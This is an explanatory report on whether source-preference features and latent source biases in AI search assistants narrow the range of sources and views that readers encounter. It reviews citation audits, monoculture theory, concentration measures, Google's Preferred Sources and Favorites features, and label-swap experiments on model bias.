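# Do source-preference features in AI assistants entrench epistemic monocultures?

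## What does it mean for AI answers to become a monoculture?

An AI assistant that searches the web answers a question by fetching pages, summarizing them and citing some of them. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the search service Perplexity all work this way, as do the AI Overviews that Google places above its ordinary results. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model draws on the retrieved documents as well as what it learned in training. Many readers stop at the summary, so the choice of sources determines much of what they learn.

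Some assistants now offer a source-preference feature, which lets users choose which publishers or sites the assistant should favour, label or search exclusively. Language models also have latent source preferences, meaning they favour some sources over others with equivalent content without anyone asking them to. Either kind of preference might contribute to an epistemic monoculture, in which many people draw their beliefs from the same few sources or methods, so they share the same errors and never encounter the alternatives.

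The worry about monoculture covers two dangers. Each reader may see only a narrow range of material, or all readers may see the same material. A town where every household reads a single, different newspaper has the first problem but not the second.

### How a searching assistant produces an answer

For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website streams to the browser while it prepares an answer. This data includes the searches, the candidate pages and the final citations. Between March and July 2026, they put 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, to several versions of the model, and ran most of the questions 20 times per version.

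The model begins by writing its own search queries, so a preference can enter before it fetches any pages. In the runs where the researchers could see the queries, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant never searched for the user's exact words. GPT-5.5 Instant averaged about 1.5 queries per answer, while the slower GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged nearly 12, spread over three rounds of searching. For Chinese questions, about 70% of GPT-5.5 Instant's runs searched only in English, which presumably excludes most Chinese-language sources. More than half of GPT-5.4 Thinking's later-round queries used the "site:" operator, which restricts a search to a named website.

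At the retrieval stage, GPT-5.5 Instant gathered about 23 main candidate pages per answer and GPT-5.4 Thinking about 74, but both cited only six to eight, even counting supporting pages attached to a cited one. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) examined this selection more closely by replaying 651 questions about American home internet through GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. All 22,315 web addresses the model cited came from its own searches. It cited 44% of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth.

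Chen and Koudas also asked the same model, with search switched off, which brands and websites it would recommend for each question. These recommendations, a measure of the model's prior knowledge, predicted its behaviour at each step. The model wrote a brand into its queries 67% of the time when it had recommended that brand for the question, against 11% otherwise. Websites it had recommended ranked higher in its results, and their odds of being cited were 1.6 times those of other websites at the same rank. These are associations, and well-known firms also have bigger sites and more coverage, which could explain part of the difference. Some of the selection depends on list position rather than the source. In a controlled test, the model cited the same page in 60% of answers when it came first in the list and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

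A preference is hardest to see in the last step, when the assistant writes the answer. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers to 11,000 real search queries with the pages those answers cited. Wikipedia was the most cited source, and its content also took up more of the summaries than its place among the citations would predict. Content from social media and forums took up less than predicted, by up to 22 percentage points. The OpenAI model in that comparison, GPT-4o-mini, is old and small, so the size of the gap may not hold for current assistants. But a citation list need not show how much each source contributed. Some of an answer may not come from any page. In 46% of the cases where Chen and Koudas's model mentioned a brand the user had not named, none of the pages it cited named that brand.

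### Where a preference comes from

Users state some preferences outright. Google's Preferred Sources feature lets them pick outlets they want to see more prominently. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports that the feature now works in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, the company's conversational search.

The assistant infers other preferences. OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT search explains that the assistant may draw on saved memories when it rewrites a query, and may add a rough location estimated from the user's IP address. In practice, stated and inferred preferences are hard to separate. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists both past chats and custom instructions among the things memory can use, so a passing remark and a deliberate instruction can shape the same search.

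The remaining preferences are built in, either because the model acquired them in training or because the provider chose them when it designed the search. Outsiders often cannot tell which. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, and that how well a page matched the query explained little of the order in which the pages came. They could not observe what else determined that order.

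Built-in preferences matter most for monoculture because they do not vary from user to user, and they may not vary much from model to model. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models on choices among scholarly papers, shopping sites and accommodation. For 10 of the 12 sources it examined most closely, no model preferred a source that another avoided. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) likewise found that models with strong preferences rank sources in much the same order, possibly because they trained on much the same web text. These findings concern how models choose among sources they are given, but the systems that supply those sources fetch quite different ones. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's model with search and Google's AI Overviews shared only 24% of their hundred most cited sites. Such differences work against the shared preferences, so similar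 preferences do not prove that every assistant serves the same pages.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and monocultures

People use these terms more loosely than the original texts do. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, describes prediction engines that build a separate universe of information for each person. The filter bubble differs from older kinds of selective reading because you are alone in it, you cannot see it, and you did not choose to enter it. Pariser contrasts this with turning on Fox News or opening *The Nation*, when you know roughly what slant to expect.

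By this test, an inferred preference can create a filter bubble in the full sense. A list of outlets that the user typed in cannot, because the user chose it, though someone who forgot the list years ago may be nearly as unaware of it as of an inferred preference. Users neither see nor choose a built-in preference, but they all share it. Huang and colleagues coined "answer bubble" for something close to this, a narrow information environment that differs by system rather than by person.

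Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, by whatever means; Pariser's filter bubble is the technological variety. An echo chamber discredits those voices. Its members have learned to distrust outside sources, and their core beliefs justify that distrust. Exposure to outside views may be enough to help someone in a bubble, who has only missed them, but it can make matters worse for someone in an echo chamber, who already has a reason to dismiss them. A source-preference feature promotes some outlets and so crowds out others, which can at most create a bubble. A user who chose preferred sources because all the others seemed to be lying was already in an echo chamber.

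In farming, a monoculture is a field planted with one crop, which is efficient until a pest that attacks that crop arrives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture of algorithms can do harm even without an outside shock. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, or it can buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, including any errors in the ranking, whereas an independent evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh.

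The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each must be better on average than the second candidate on the same list. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, even though the two firms would make better hires in total if both used human evaluators.

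The theorem does not apply directly to AI answers because readers, unlike firms, can share an article without using it up. But losing independence can still make a group less accurate. Suppose three people face a yes-or-no question, and each relies on a different source that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three switch to a single source that is right 85% of the time, each person is better informed, but their majority is right only 85% of the time.

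Later work is less critical of monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the most common complaint, that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same. They accept that a single algorithm loses the wisdom of crowds and explores too little, provided it is no better than each of the ones it replaces. But giving everyone an ensemble of the various algorithms would do at least as well as the original variety, if it could be built in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measured the welfare loss in a closely related hiring model and found it modest.

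In the example of the three sources, an assistant that consulted all of them and reported the majority view would give every user an answer that is right 89.6% of the time. Users would lose nothing by all reading the same answer. A population that shares one assistant therefore becomes an epistemic monoculture only when the shared answer draws on few independent sources.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extend the idea from decisions to knowledge. They describe a monoculture of knowing, in which one way of asking and settling questions crowds out the rest, and a monoculture of knowers, in which one standpoint crowds out the rest and is mistaken for objectivity. They write about science, and they warn of a risk more than they measure it. But they add that people inside a monoculture may not notice it, a possibility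 the hiring models leave out. Researchers who test only the hypotheses that suit their tools can come to believe that they are exploring every hypothesis.

### Measuring the range of sources

Three measures are common in studies of concentration. Let $p_i$ be the share of citations (or of reading) that goes to source $i$, so that the shares of all $n$ sources add up to 1.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, with the shares in percent:

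$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (100\,p_i)^2$$

It runs from near 0, for many small sources, to 10,000 for a single one. The effective number of sources turns the same sum upside down:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_{i} p_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{\text{HHI}}$$

$N$ is the number of equally used sources that would be as concentrated as the ones observed. The Gini index measures inequality instead. With the sources in order from the smallest share $p_1$ to the largest $p_n$, and scaled to run from 0 (all equal) to 1 (everything to one source), it is

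$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i} i\,p_i - (n+1)}{n-1}$$

If four outlets have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the HHI is 3,000, the effective number is 3.3 and the Gini index is 0.33. Adding 96 outlets that nobody cites leaves the HHI and the effective number unchanged but raises the Gini index to about 0.98. A Gini figure therefore means little unless readers know which outlets the researchers counted.

Counting owners can be just as misleading. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) identified 215 owners of news sites in Britain and only 26 in Türkiye. Yet news traffic is more concentrated in Britain, with an HHI of 1,877 against 1,360 in Türkiye, because the BBC alone draws 40% of British news traffic. These scores correspond to about 5.3 effective owners in Britain and 7.4 in Türkiye.

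Any of these measures can describe one person or a whole population. Range per reader is how many different sources or views one person sees, and range across readers is how many the whole population sees. The table shows both, as effective numbers, for four readers who read equal amounts and have four outlets to choose from.

| Who reads what | Range per reader | Range across readers |
|---|---|---|
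| Everyone reads all four outlets equally | 4 | 4 |
| Each reads a different outlet and no other | 1 | 4 |
| Everyone reads the same outlet and no other | 1 | 1 |
| Each gives half their reading to a different favourite and splits the rest equally | 3 | 4 |
| Everyone gives half their reading to the same favourite and splits the rest equally | 3 | 3 |

If the readers start in the top row and each then tells the assistant to use only a favourite outlet, the range per reader falls from 4 to 1. The range across readers stays the same if their favourites differ, but also falls if they all choose the same one. The last two rows show a milder version, in which the feature promotes a source without excluding the others.

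A preference feature can even widen the population's range. If an assistant by default sends every reader to outlets A and B equally, the range is 2 both per reader and across readers. If each reader instead picks a different one of the four outlets, the range per reader falls to 1 while the range across readers rises to 4. The effect therefore depends largely on how narrow the default was and how much readers' choices agree, both of which vary from case to case.

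Averages can fall in one direction only. When people read equal amounts, the pooled shares are never more concentrated than the average reader's (a consequence of Jensen's inequality, which Carragher and Carley note in a similar setting). So a healthy range across readers is no evidence that any individual reads widely. In real audiences the gap is large. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied people searching the archive of *The Washington Post*. Among those who saw ordinary search results, the average reader covered the equivalent of 4.6 topics and the group as a whole 44. (They computed the effective number from Shannon entropy, another measure of spread. The two formulas agree when shares are equal and differ a little otherwise: the four unequal outlets above come out at 3.6 instead of 3.3.)

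### Outlets are not views

Those were topics, and most audits count websites, but neither count measures the range of views. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who reads the same headline in a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident with each copy. Similarly, four sites that carry the same news-agency report count as four outlets but give only one account of events. Common ownership is a weaker version of the problem. In Carragher and Carley's data, concentration is a median 1.3 times higher when measured by owner instead of by outlet. Counting outlets can also understate the range of views, since a single newspaper may print columnists who disagree with each other. An effective number of sources is best treated as a rough proxy for the range of views, and a poor one where outlets copy each other.

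Nguyen also warns about agreement that readers create by choosing like-minded sources. If I trust only people who already believe in the Paleo diet, their agreement about it gives me almost no evidence that they are right, even if each of them reached the belief independently. The same applies to agreement among an assistant's citations when the user has filled the source list with like-minded outlets. Relying on a few sources chosen for their track record, however, can be quite reasonable.

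### What "entrench" adds

A source preference entrenches a monoculture only if it narrows what people see and that narrowing persists or grows. An audit from a single date cannot show this, however lopsided the citations are.

An assistant can also constantly replace the pages it uses while returning to the same publishers, so tracking pages alone can hide entrenchment. Chen and Koudas measured how far ChatGPT's preferences among a website's pages carried over from one fortnight to another. Adjacent fortnights shared 40% of the variation, and fortnights ten weeks apart shared only 14%. Jiang and colleagues repeated the same questions many times and found that the candidate sites overlapped more from run to run than the exact pages did, with a similarity of about 0.40 against 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

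A user's stated list of preferred sources stays in force until the user edits it. Reliance on those sources grows only through some kind of feedback loop. For instance, an assistant's memory might store a reader's favourite outlets from past chats and add them to new searches, which gives the reader more from those outlets to discuss in later chats.

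## What do source-preference features change in an answer?

Source-preference features differ mainly in strength. The weakest is a label, which marks links from the sources a user has chosen and changes nothing else in the answer. A boost raises the chosen sources in the ranking, so their pages displace others. A restriction limits the search to the chosen sources.

An invented example shows how much the strength of a source preference matters. Suppose an assistant scores each page for relevance and cites the four best. Outlets A, B, C and D have one page each, scoring 0.90, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.78. The user's preferred outlet, P, has three pages, scoring 0.76, 0.74 and 0.70. With no preference set, the assistant cites A, B, C and D. Labelling links to preferred sources would not change this answer, because it contains no link to P.

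Now let the assistant add a bonus to every page from P. A bonus of 0.05 lifts P's best page to 0.81, enough to take D's place, and the answer still cites four outlets equally. A bonus of 0.15 lifts P's pages to 0.91, 0.89 and 0.85. Two of them reach the top four, C drops out along with D, and P holds half of the citations. The effective number of outlets falls to

$$N = \frac{1}{0.5^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 2.67$$

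Under a restriction only P's three pages remain, the fourth place stays empty and the effective number is 1.

The effective number of outlets falls in steps as the bonus grows. P's first page is included once the bonus passes 0.02, its second at 0.08 and its third at 0.16, when the effective number drops to 1.6. If the assistant allowed each outlet only one page, no bonus could push the number below four.

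The table also shows the range across readers, assuming that half chose P, half set no preference, and all read equal amounts.

| Setting | Outlets cited, in order | Range per reader, for those who chose P | Range across readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, or a label | A, B, C, D | 4 | 4 |
| Bonus of 0.05 | A, B, C, P | 4 | 4.57 |
| Bonus of 0.15 | P, A, P, B | 2.67 | 4.57 |
| Restriction | P, P, P | 1 | 3.2 |

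Either bonus widens the range across readers, because P reaches people who would not otherwise have seen it, while the other half of readers still see C and D. Only the restriction narrows that range. If every reader had chosen P, the range across readers would match the range per reader.

### From Preferred Sources to Favorites

Google's feature has grown stronger over time. It began in June 2025 as an opt-in experiment for English-language users in the United States and India, and affected only Top Stories, the block of news articles in Google's search results. Thompson (2025), in *6 ways to get a more customized Search experience*, promised that chosen sites would appear there in addition to the usual results. Google opened the feature to everyone in the two countries on 12 August. Osborn (2025), in *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search*, explained that a chosen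 site gains prominence only when it has published something fresh and relevant to the search. He also reported that over half of the early testers had picked four or more sources. Most testers therefore wanted more than one favourite, though people who volunteer to test a news setting may be unusually keen readers, and four outlets can share one outlook.

Google extended the feature to English-language users worldwide in December 2025 and to all supported languages in April 2026. On 27 May 2026 it reached AI Overviews and AI Mode. By then AI Mode alone had more than a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

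Google also recruited publishers to promote the feature. On 20 August it released a button that publishers can embed in their own pages (Loew, 2026, *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*). One click adds the site to the reader's preferred sources and returns them to the article. Press Gazette reported that *The Telegraph*, *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mail* were early adopters. Readers who use the button choose an outlet while they are reading it, so their lists probably reflect existing habits. Outlets with large audiences also get more chances to be chosen.

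On 1 December 2026 Google merged Preferred Sources with the follow button in Discover, its personalized feed of articles, and named the result Favorites. *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's statement that existing choices from both features become Favorites automatically. Keverenge (2026), in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover*, points out that a choice to follow a publisher in Discover therefore now also applies in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Someone who followed a football site to liven up their feed has now set a preference for AI answers too, although they chose the site for a different purpose.

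Readers can also select only whole domains or subdomains, so they cannot favour a newspaper's science pages without its opinion pages unless the two are on separate subdomains. In June 2026, Google began testing a setting that lets website owners withdraw from its AI features. A site that has withdrawn cannot appear in those features, even for readers who have chosen it as a favourite.

### Does the text change, or only the links?

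Press reports have sometimes described the feature as much stronger than it is. Samaddar wrote in *Google Will Now Add Preferred Sources to AI Overviews* that Google would compile its summaries from users' preferred sources and turn to other sites only when those had nothing relevant, which would come close to a restriction. In its 27 May announcement, *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, Google promised only to label links from users' chosen sources so that they would be easier to spot.

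Google's instructions for website owners are more precise, and they have changed. As late as November 2026, Google promised chosen sites a better chance of appearing in Top Stories, but for AI Mode and AI Overviews it wrote only that their content "can be highlighted" with a badge. So for its first months in AI answers, the feature was officially just a label. In the version that accompanies Favorites, Google promises that a favourite site is "more likely to appear as a supporting link" in both AI features, but does not disclose the size of this boost. Google does not promise any change to the text of the answer in either version.

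A boost to the links might still affect the text indirectly. Google's *AI features and your website* says that the company's models run several related searches for one question and identify more supporting pages while generating the response. A boosted page could shape the text if the model reads it before it finishes writing, but not if the system attaches links to sentences it has already written. Google does not specify which happens. When it offered website owners the right to withdraw, it distinguished between appearing in an AI response and helping to "ground" it, which means supplying material that the text relies on. Its promise to favourite sites covers only appearing in the response.

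The documented effect of a Google preference is on the supporting links. Readers who never open those links should expect much the same summary whether they choose five favourite sources or none. For those who do, the label and the boost can change which pages they read next. John Mueller of Google has said that the feature works alongside the company's ranking systems and does not override them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search*, but he was speaking before the boost reached AI answers.

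### What Google's figures measure

Google has reported that people had selected nearly 90,000 different sources by December 2025, more than 345,000 by May 2026 and more than 600,000 by August. Keverenge reports that use of the feature grew more than sevenfold during 2026. The source counts are a poor measure of concentration, because a source that one person selected counts as much as a source that a million people selected. If half of all selections went to a single outlet, the effective number of sources would be below four even with 600,000 on the list. Outsiders would need each source's share of the selections to tell whether readers' choices converge, and Google's announcements don't include those shares.

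Google's other much-quoted figure is that preferred sources get twice as many clicks, a claim it has worded in several ways. In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, Stein and Zaidi (2025) wrote that people click on a site "twice as much on average" once they have chosen it. In an April 2026 post quoted by PPC Land, Google executive Nick Fox described the figure as a change in behaviour after people mark a site. By May, the claim was that people are twice as likely to click through to a preferred source, which Search Engine Journal interpreted as a comparison with other links. The journal added that Google had not disclosed how it measured the figure or whether it had accounted for what users were trying to find.

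The wording matters because the figure's meaning depends on what Google compared. If Google compared preferred links with other links, the figure may show only that people click on outlets they already like. Comparing the same people before and after they chose a site would be better, but people may choose a site just as their interest in it is growing. Top Stories also gave chosen sites more prominent places, and links higher on the page attract more clicks with or without a badge.

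The figure also doesn't describe AI answers. Google first published it more than five months before the feature reached AI Overviews and AI Mode, and repeated it on the day of that launch. The closest evidence is about a related label, which marks links from publications the user subscribes to. In a passage quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways*, Google wrote that people in early tests were "significantly more likely" to click links with that label, but it gave no number. Whether extra clicks could make a preference stronger over time depends on what Google does with them.

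### Labels that a third party assigns

A label can reflect a third party's judgment rather than the user's own choices. NewsGuard is a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites on a scale up to 100. In May 2026 it extended its browser add-on to ChatGPT and Gemini, where the add-on shows a trust score next to each source the assistant cites (NewsGuard, 2026). When ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about border crossings in Ukraine, the add-on showed a score of 15. OpenAI and Google did not build these ratings into their assistants, so users need a NewsGuard subscription to see them, which costs $4.95 a month after a free trial.

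The ratings can supply information that an answer omits. NewsGuard analysts examined 168 chatbot answers about American elections and found that 48% cited at least one partisan site designed to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that NewsGuard has a commercial stake in this problem because it sells a product meant to fix it.

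If users follow these labels when deciding what to open, Google's badge would send each person back to familiar outlets. This could reduce the range each person reads, while different people still read different things. NewsGuard's scores would steer all its subscribers towards the same highly rated outlets and away from the same poorly rated ones. Any narrowing would then make subscribers' reading more alike, although a subscriber who stopped reading propaganda might count that as a gain. NewsGuard's announcement includes no data on whether the scores change what people click.

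### Restricting the search

ChatGPT can restrict which sources it searches in deep research, a mode that reads many sources and writes a long report with citations. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI announced that users could focus this mode on specific websites, according to the release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026). The user lists sites when starting a task, and a switch beside the list controls how ChatGPT uses them. If the switch is off, ChatGPT searches only those sites. If it is on, ChatGPT gives them more weight but also searches the rest of the web, as OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains. A user who lists sites therefore gets the restriction unless they turn the switch on.

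Unlike Google's badge, this setting can change the text, because ChatGPT writes the report from what it finds. But the report can also draw on uploaded files, connected apps such as Google Drive, and what the model learned in training, which a list of permitted websites cannot remove. As noted earlier, a model often mentioned brands that appeared on none of the pages it cited, which suggests that a report restricted to two websites may contain claims that came from neither. The citations would then make the report look narrower and better supported than it was.

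Developers who build on an AI company's search can restrict other people's searches with an allow-list, a list of the only domains the search may use. Perplexity offers customizable sources through its paid developer interface, and described this as a top request. Readers may not know that the developer has set such a list.

Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's media company, seems to be an example. In August 2025 it launched an AI search tool powered by Perplexity. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compared the tool's answers to seven questions with those from Perplexity's public website at about the same time. On Truth Social, FoxNews.com was the most common or only source in all seven answers, and the others were Fox Business, *The Washington Times* and *The Epoch Times*. Perplexity's own site drew on a wider mix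 that included Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and *Politico*, and none of its sources appeared in Truth Social's answers.

Truth Social's announcement had not mentioned any restriction, and its parent company did not respond to Axios, which it was suing for defamation at the time. A Perplexity spokesperson said that Truth Social would have set any limit on sources. The results fit an allow-list very well, but nobody confirmed that one existed.

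The answers were mostly similar. Axios asked, for instance, whether Trump lost the 2020 election and whether Hillary Clinton had ever been charged with a crime. Such questions have factual answers that even a partisan outlet will usually report somewhere, and the model may have known them already. The test had seven questions, nearly all about well-known events, so it doesn't show how the same sources would affect an answer about immigration or tax policy. But it does show that an assistant can replace every source without changing the substance of an answer much, although readers who click through to check the answer would still end up at Fox News. A count of outlets may therefore overstate how far a restriction narrows the views that readers get.

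A restriction chosen by the provider can also be publicly disclosed and broad. In June 2026 NewsGuard (2026) launched its own chatbot, which answers only from 12,000 publishers its journalists have vetted, and the company advertises this restriction as the product's main attraction. The restriction is as strict in form as a list of four websites, but it leaves far more room for variety.

### Preferences in an assistant's memory

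A preference saved in memory or custom instructions can also steer later searches. It is less precise than a list of sites, because the model has to interpret it for each question, but it can have a strong effect.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested the effect of a source preference by adding a preferred publisher to AI agents' memory. This raised the chance that the publisher would be among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and 39 for right-leaning ones. No other cue in the study had as strong an effect. The effect held for every combination of model and political leaning except Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with left-leaning publishers, where the estimated increase was 12 points and could have been due to chance.

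The averages combine two different effects. Claude models already cited most of the sources available to them, so the preference mainly changed the order. The preferred publisher's chance of being cited at all rose by at most 16 points, while its chance of being cited first rose by 10 to 54 points. OpenAI's models cite fewer sources, and the preference more often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out. When a preference for a right-leaning publisher was stored in memory, GPT-6 Luna put that publisher among the top three citations in 58% of answers, up from 8%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each did so in 78%, up from 24%.

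In terms of the ranking example, a sentence in memory worked as a large boost. Its effect on the range of sources each reader sees is less clear. Moving a publisher from sixth place to first leaves the list as varied as before, although a reader who opens only the top link will see a different source. A newly cited publisher may replace another or lengthen the list. The figures also cover only citations, so they don't show whether the models wrote anything different.

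Nobody has yet published an independent audit of how Google's Favorites, or a list of sites in ChatGPT's deep research, changes what an answer cites or claims. Most audits of AI citations could not detect such an effect, because researchers try to remove personalization before they begin. *Sources of Truth* (2026), which examined citations in answers about mental health, told annotators to log out, clear the session and use private browsing where possible. That is good practice for studying an assistant's default behavior, but it also excludes any preference stored in an account.

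An audit of the features themselves would need to put the same questions, at the same time, to pairs of accounts that differ only in their chosen sources. It would have to repeat each question, since citations vary between runs even when nothing else changes, and compare the wording of the answers as well as the links. Any researchers who recorded such pairs for Google before December 2026 could repeat the comparison now to see what changed when the company began promising a boost instead of a label.

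## Which sources do models favour when nobody asks them to?

A source-preference feature acts on a model that already favours some sources. Citation counts alone are not enough to identify these preferences. An assistant may cite Reuters more often than a local paper because it favours Reuters, or because Reuters had the better article or ranked higher in the search results. To separate these explanations, researchers keep the article the same and change only the source name attached to it.

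### The same story under another name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested 12 language models by asking which of two news stories met higher journalistic standards. The stories meant the same thing but were attributed to different outlets, so a model that judged only the text would pick each outlet about half the time. The larger models clearly favoured some outlets, and their preferences were more uneven for news than for academic journals or shopping sites.

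Some preferences were sensible. When choosing research papers, models picked the one attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health, but only 19% if it was computer vision. Others were harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under that name, but only 53% under its handle on the social network X.

The researchers then used real articles from AllSides, an American site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles. In one version they hid the outlets' names, in another they showed them, and in a third they showed them but told the model not to favour any source. In the other three versions, they swapped the names between articles.

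The label swaps separate a preference for a source from a preference for its content. Suppose a model keeps choosing CNN's article over Fox News's. It may favour CNN itself or the way CNN covered the story. If the model still chooses the same text after the two articles trade labels, it was responding to the content, but if it switches to the text now labelled CNN, it was responding to the name.

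Outlet names strongly affected the larger models' choices. These models often chose stories with a right-leaning perspective when the stories carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Content also mattered. The models were already less likely to choose right-leaning stories, and the outlets' names widened that gap. If an audit finds few citations of conservative outlets, the auditors therefore can't tell whether the model disfavours the outlets' arguments or their names.

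Telling the models not to be biased did little, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist stories. But instructions did work in another of the study's tests, where models chose among Amazon sellers. When told to prioritize price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. Giving a model a new criterion seems easier than making it drop one it already uses.

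### Official sources and repeated text

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented outlets in *Whose Facts Win?* because real ones have reputations and political leanings. They showed 13 openly downloadable models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They then measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources.

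Across the models, government agencies ranked above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. All 13 models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. If assistants behave the same way, outlets that are already popular will get an extra advantage, which would narrow the range of sources that readers as a group see.

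Repetition could reverse this ranking. When two social media accounts supplied identical tables that contradicted a government agency's, every model favoured the social media version. To test whether the models were following the majority, the researchers tried two variations. Attributing a single table to both accounts shifted the preference by only 6 percentage points on average. Printing the table twice under the same account shifted it by 30, nearly as much as the 34 points for two tables from two accounts. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources.

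An AI assistant could give extra weight to a news-agency report because several sites had reprinted it. Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped only partly. Retraining one small model and adding a prompt about credibility worked better, reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79% while preserving most of the model's original source preferences. But these were multiple-choice tests in which the models could not reason before answering, so current assistants may be less easily swayed.

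### How strong are the preferences in real searches?

In a real search, the results differ in content as well as source. *Source Preference in the Wild* tested 12 models on such searches, using 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers. It did not cover news, so its figures may not apply to news outlets.

Each search returned up to ten results. A separate language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met. It could not see where the results came from. The researchers then paired results from different sources that met exactly the same requirements.

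They also had to remove the advantage of appearing near the top, so they showed each list repeatedly, moving every result along one place each time, until each had appeared once in every position. They could then compare two results in the same position, for example by checking whether the model chose the Walmart product when it was third and whether it chose the Amazon product when that was third.

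A source wins a comparison if the model chooses its result and not the other source's. If the model chooses both or neither, the comparison is a tie. Simple win rates would be misleading, because a source could look popular merely by facing weak competitors. The researchers therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates ratings from paired contests and takes the strength of each opponent into account. If sources $s$ and $t$ have ratings $\beta_s$ and $\beta_t$, the probabilities that $s$ wins, that $t$ wins and that they tie are proportional to

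$$e^{\beta_s}, \qquad e^{\beta_t}, \qquad \nu\, e^{(\beta_s+\beta_t)/2}$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. The average source has a rating of 0. The preference score $\tau_s$ is the probability that source $s$ beats this average source minus the probability that it loses:

$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu\, e^{\beta_s/2}}$$

For example, suppose $\nu$ is 2 and a source has a rating of 0.6. It beats the average source 33% of the time, loses 18% of the time and ties the rest of the time. Its score is about 0.15, so the model chooses its results 15 percentage points more often than equally suitable ones from the average source.

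The researchers looked most closely at the four most frequent sources in each domain, which gave 144 combinations of model and source. In 110 of them the model clearly preferred or disfavoured the source. The median score was 15 points above average for preferred sources and 18 below for disfavoured ones.

The models largely agreed on which sources to favour. They also distinguished between similar businesses. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half disfavoured Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so there is little reason to expect these preferences to fade as models improve.

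The preferences could also outweigh quality. The researchers paired results so that one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted how often the model chose the less suitable result when it chose exactly one of the two.

| Source of the less suitable result | Source of the more suitable result | How often the model chose the less suitable one (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Disfavoured | 68% |
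| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Disfavoured | Preferred | 2% |

These percentages exclude cases where the model chose both results or neither, so they aren't shares of all searches. Still, the models often rejected a disfavoured site even when it had the better result. Because the models mostly disfavour the same sites, a user who switched to another assistant would often encounter the same bias.

Two further experiments confirmed that the source's name was partly responsible. Hiding names and web addresses weakened the preferences, and restoring only the addresses brought back most of the difference. The researchers also swapped the sources shown on pairs of equally suitable results. For every model in every domain, the same result did better under a preferred source's name, by 19 to 65 percentage points in shopping and by smaller amounts for hotels and papers.

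### Where the preferences come from, and what weakens them

How often training data mentions an outlet does not explain the preferences well. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* counted how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. The models ranked Fox News low although it appeared often, and ranked CNN and the BBC high although they appeared less often.

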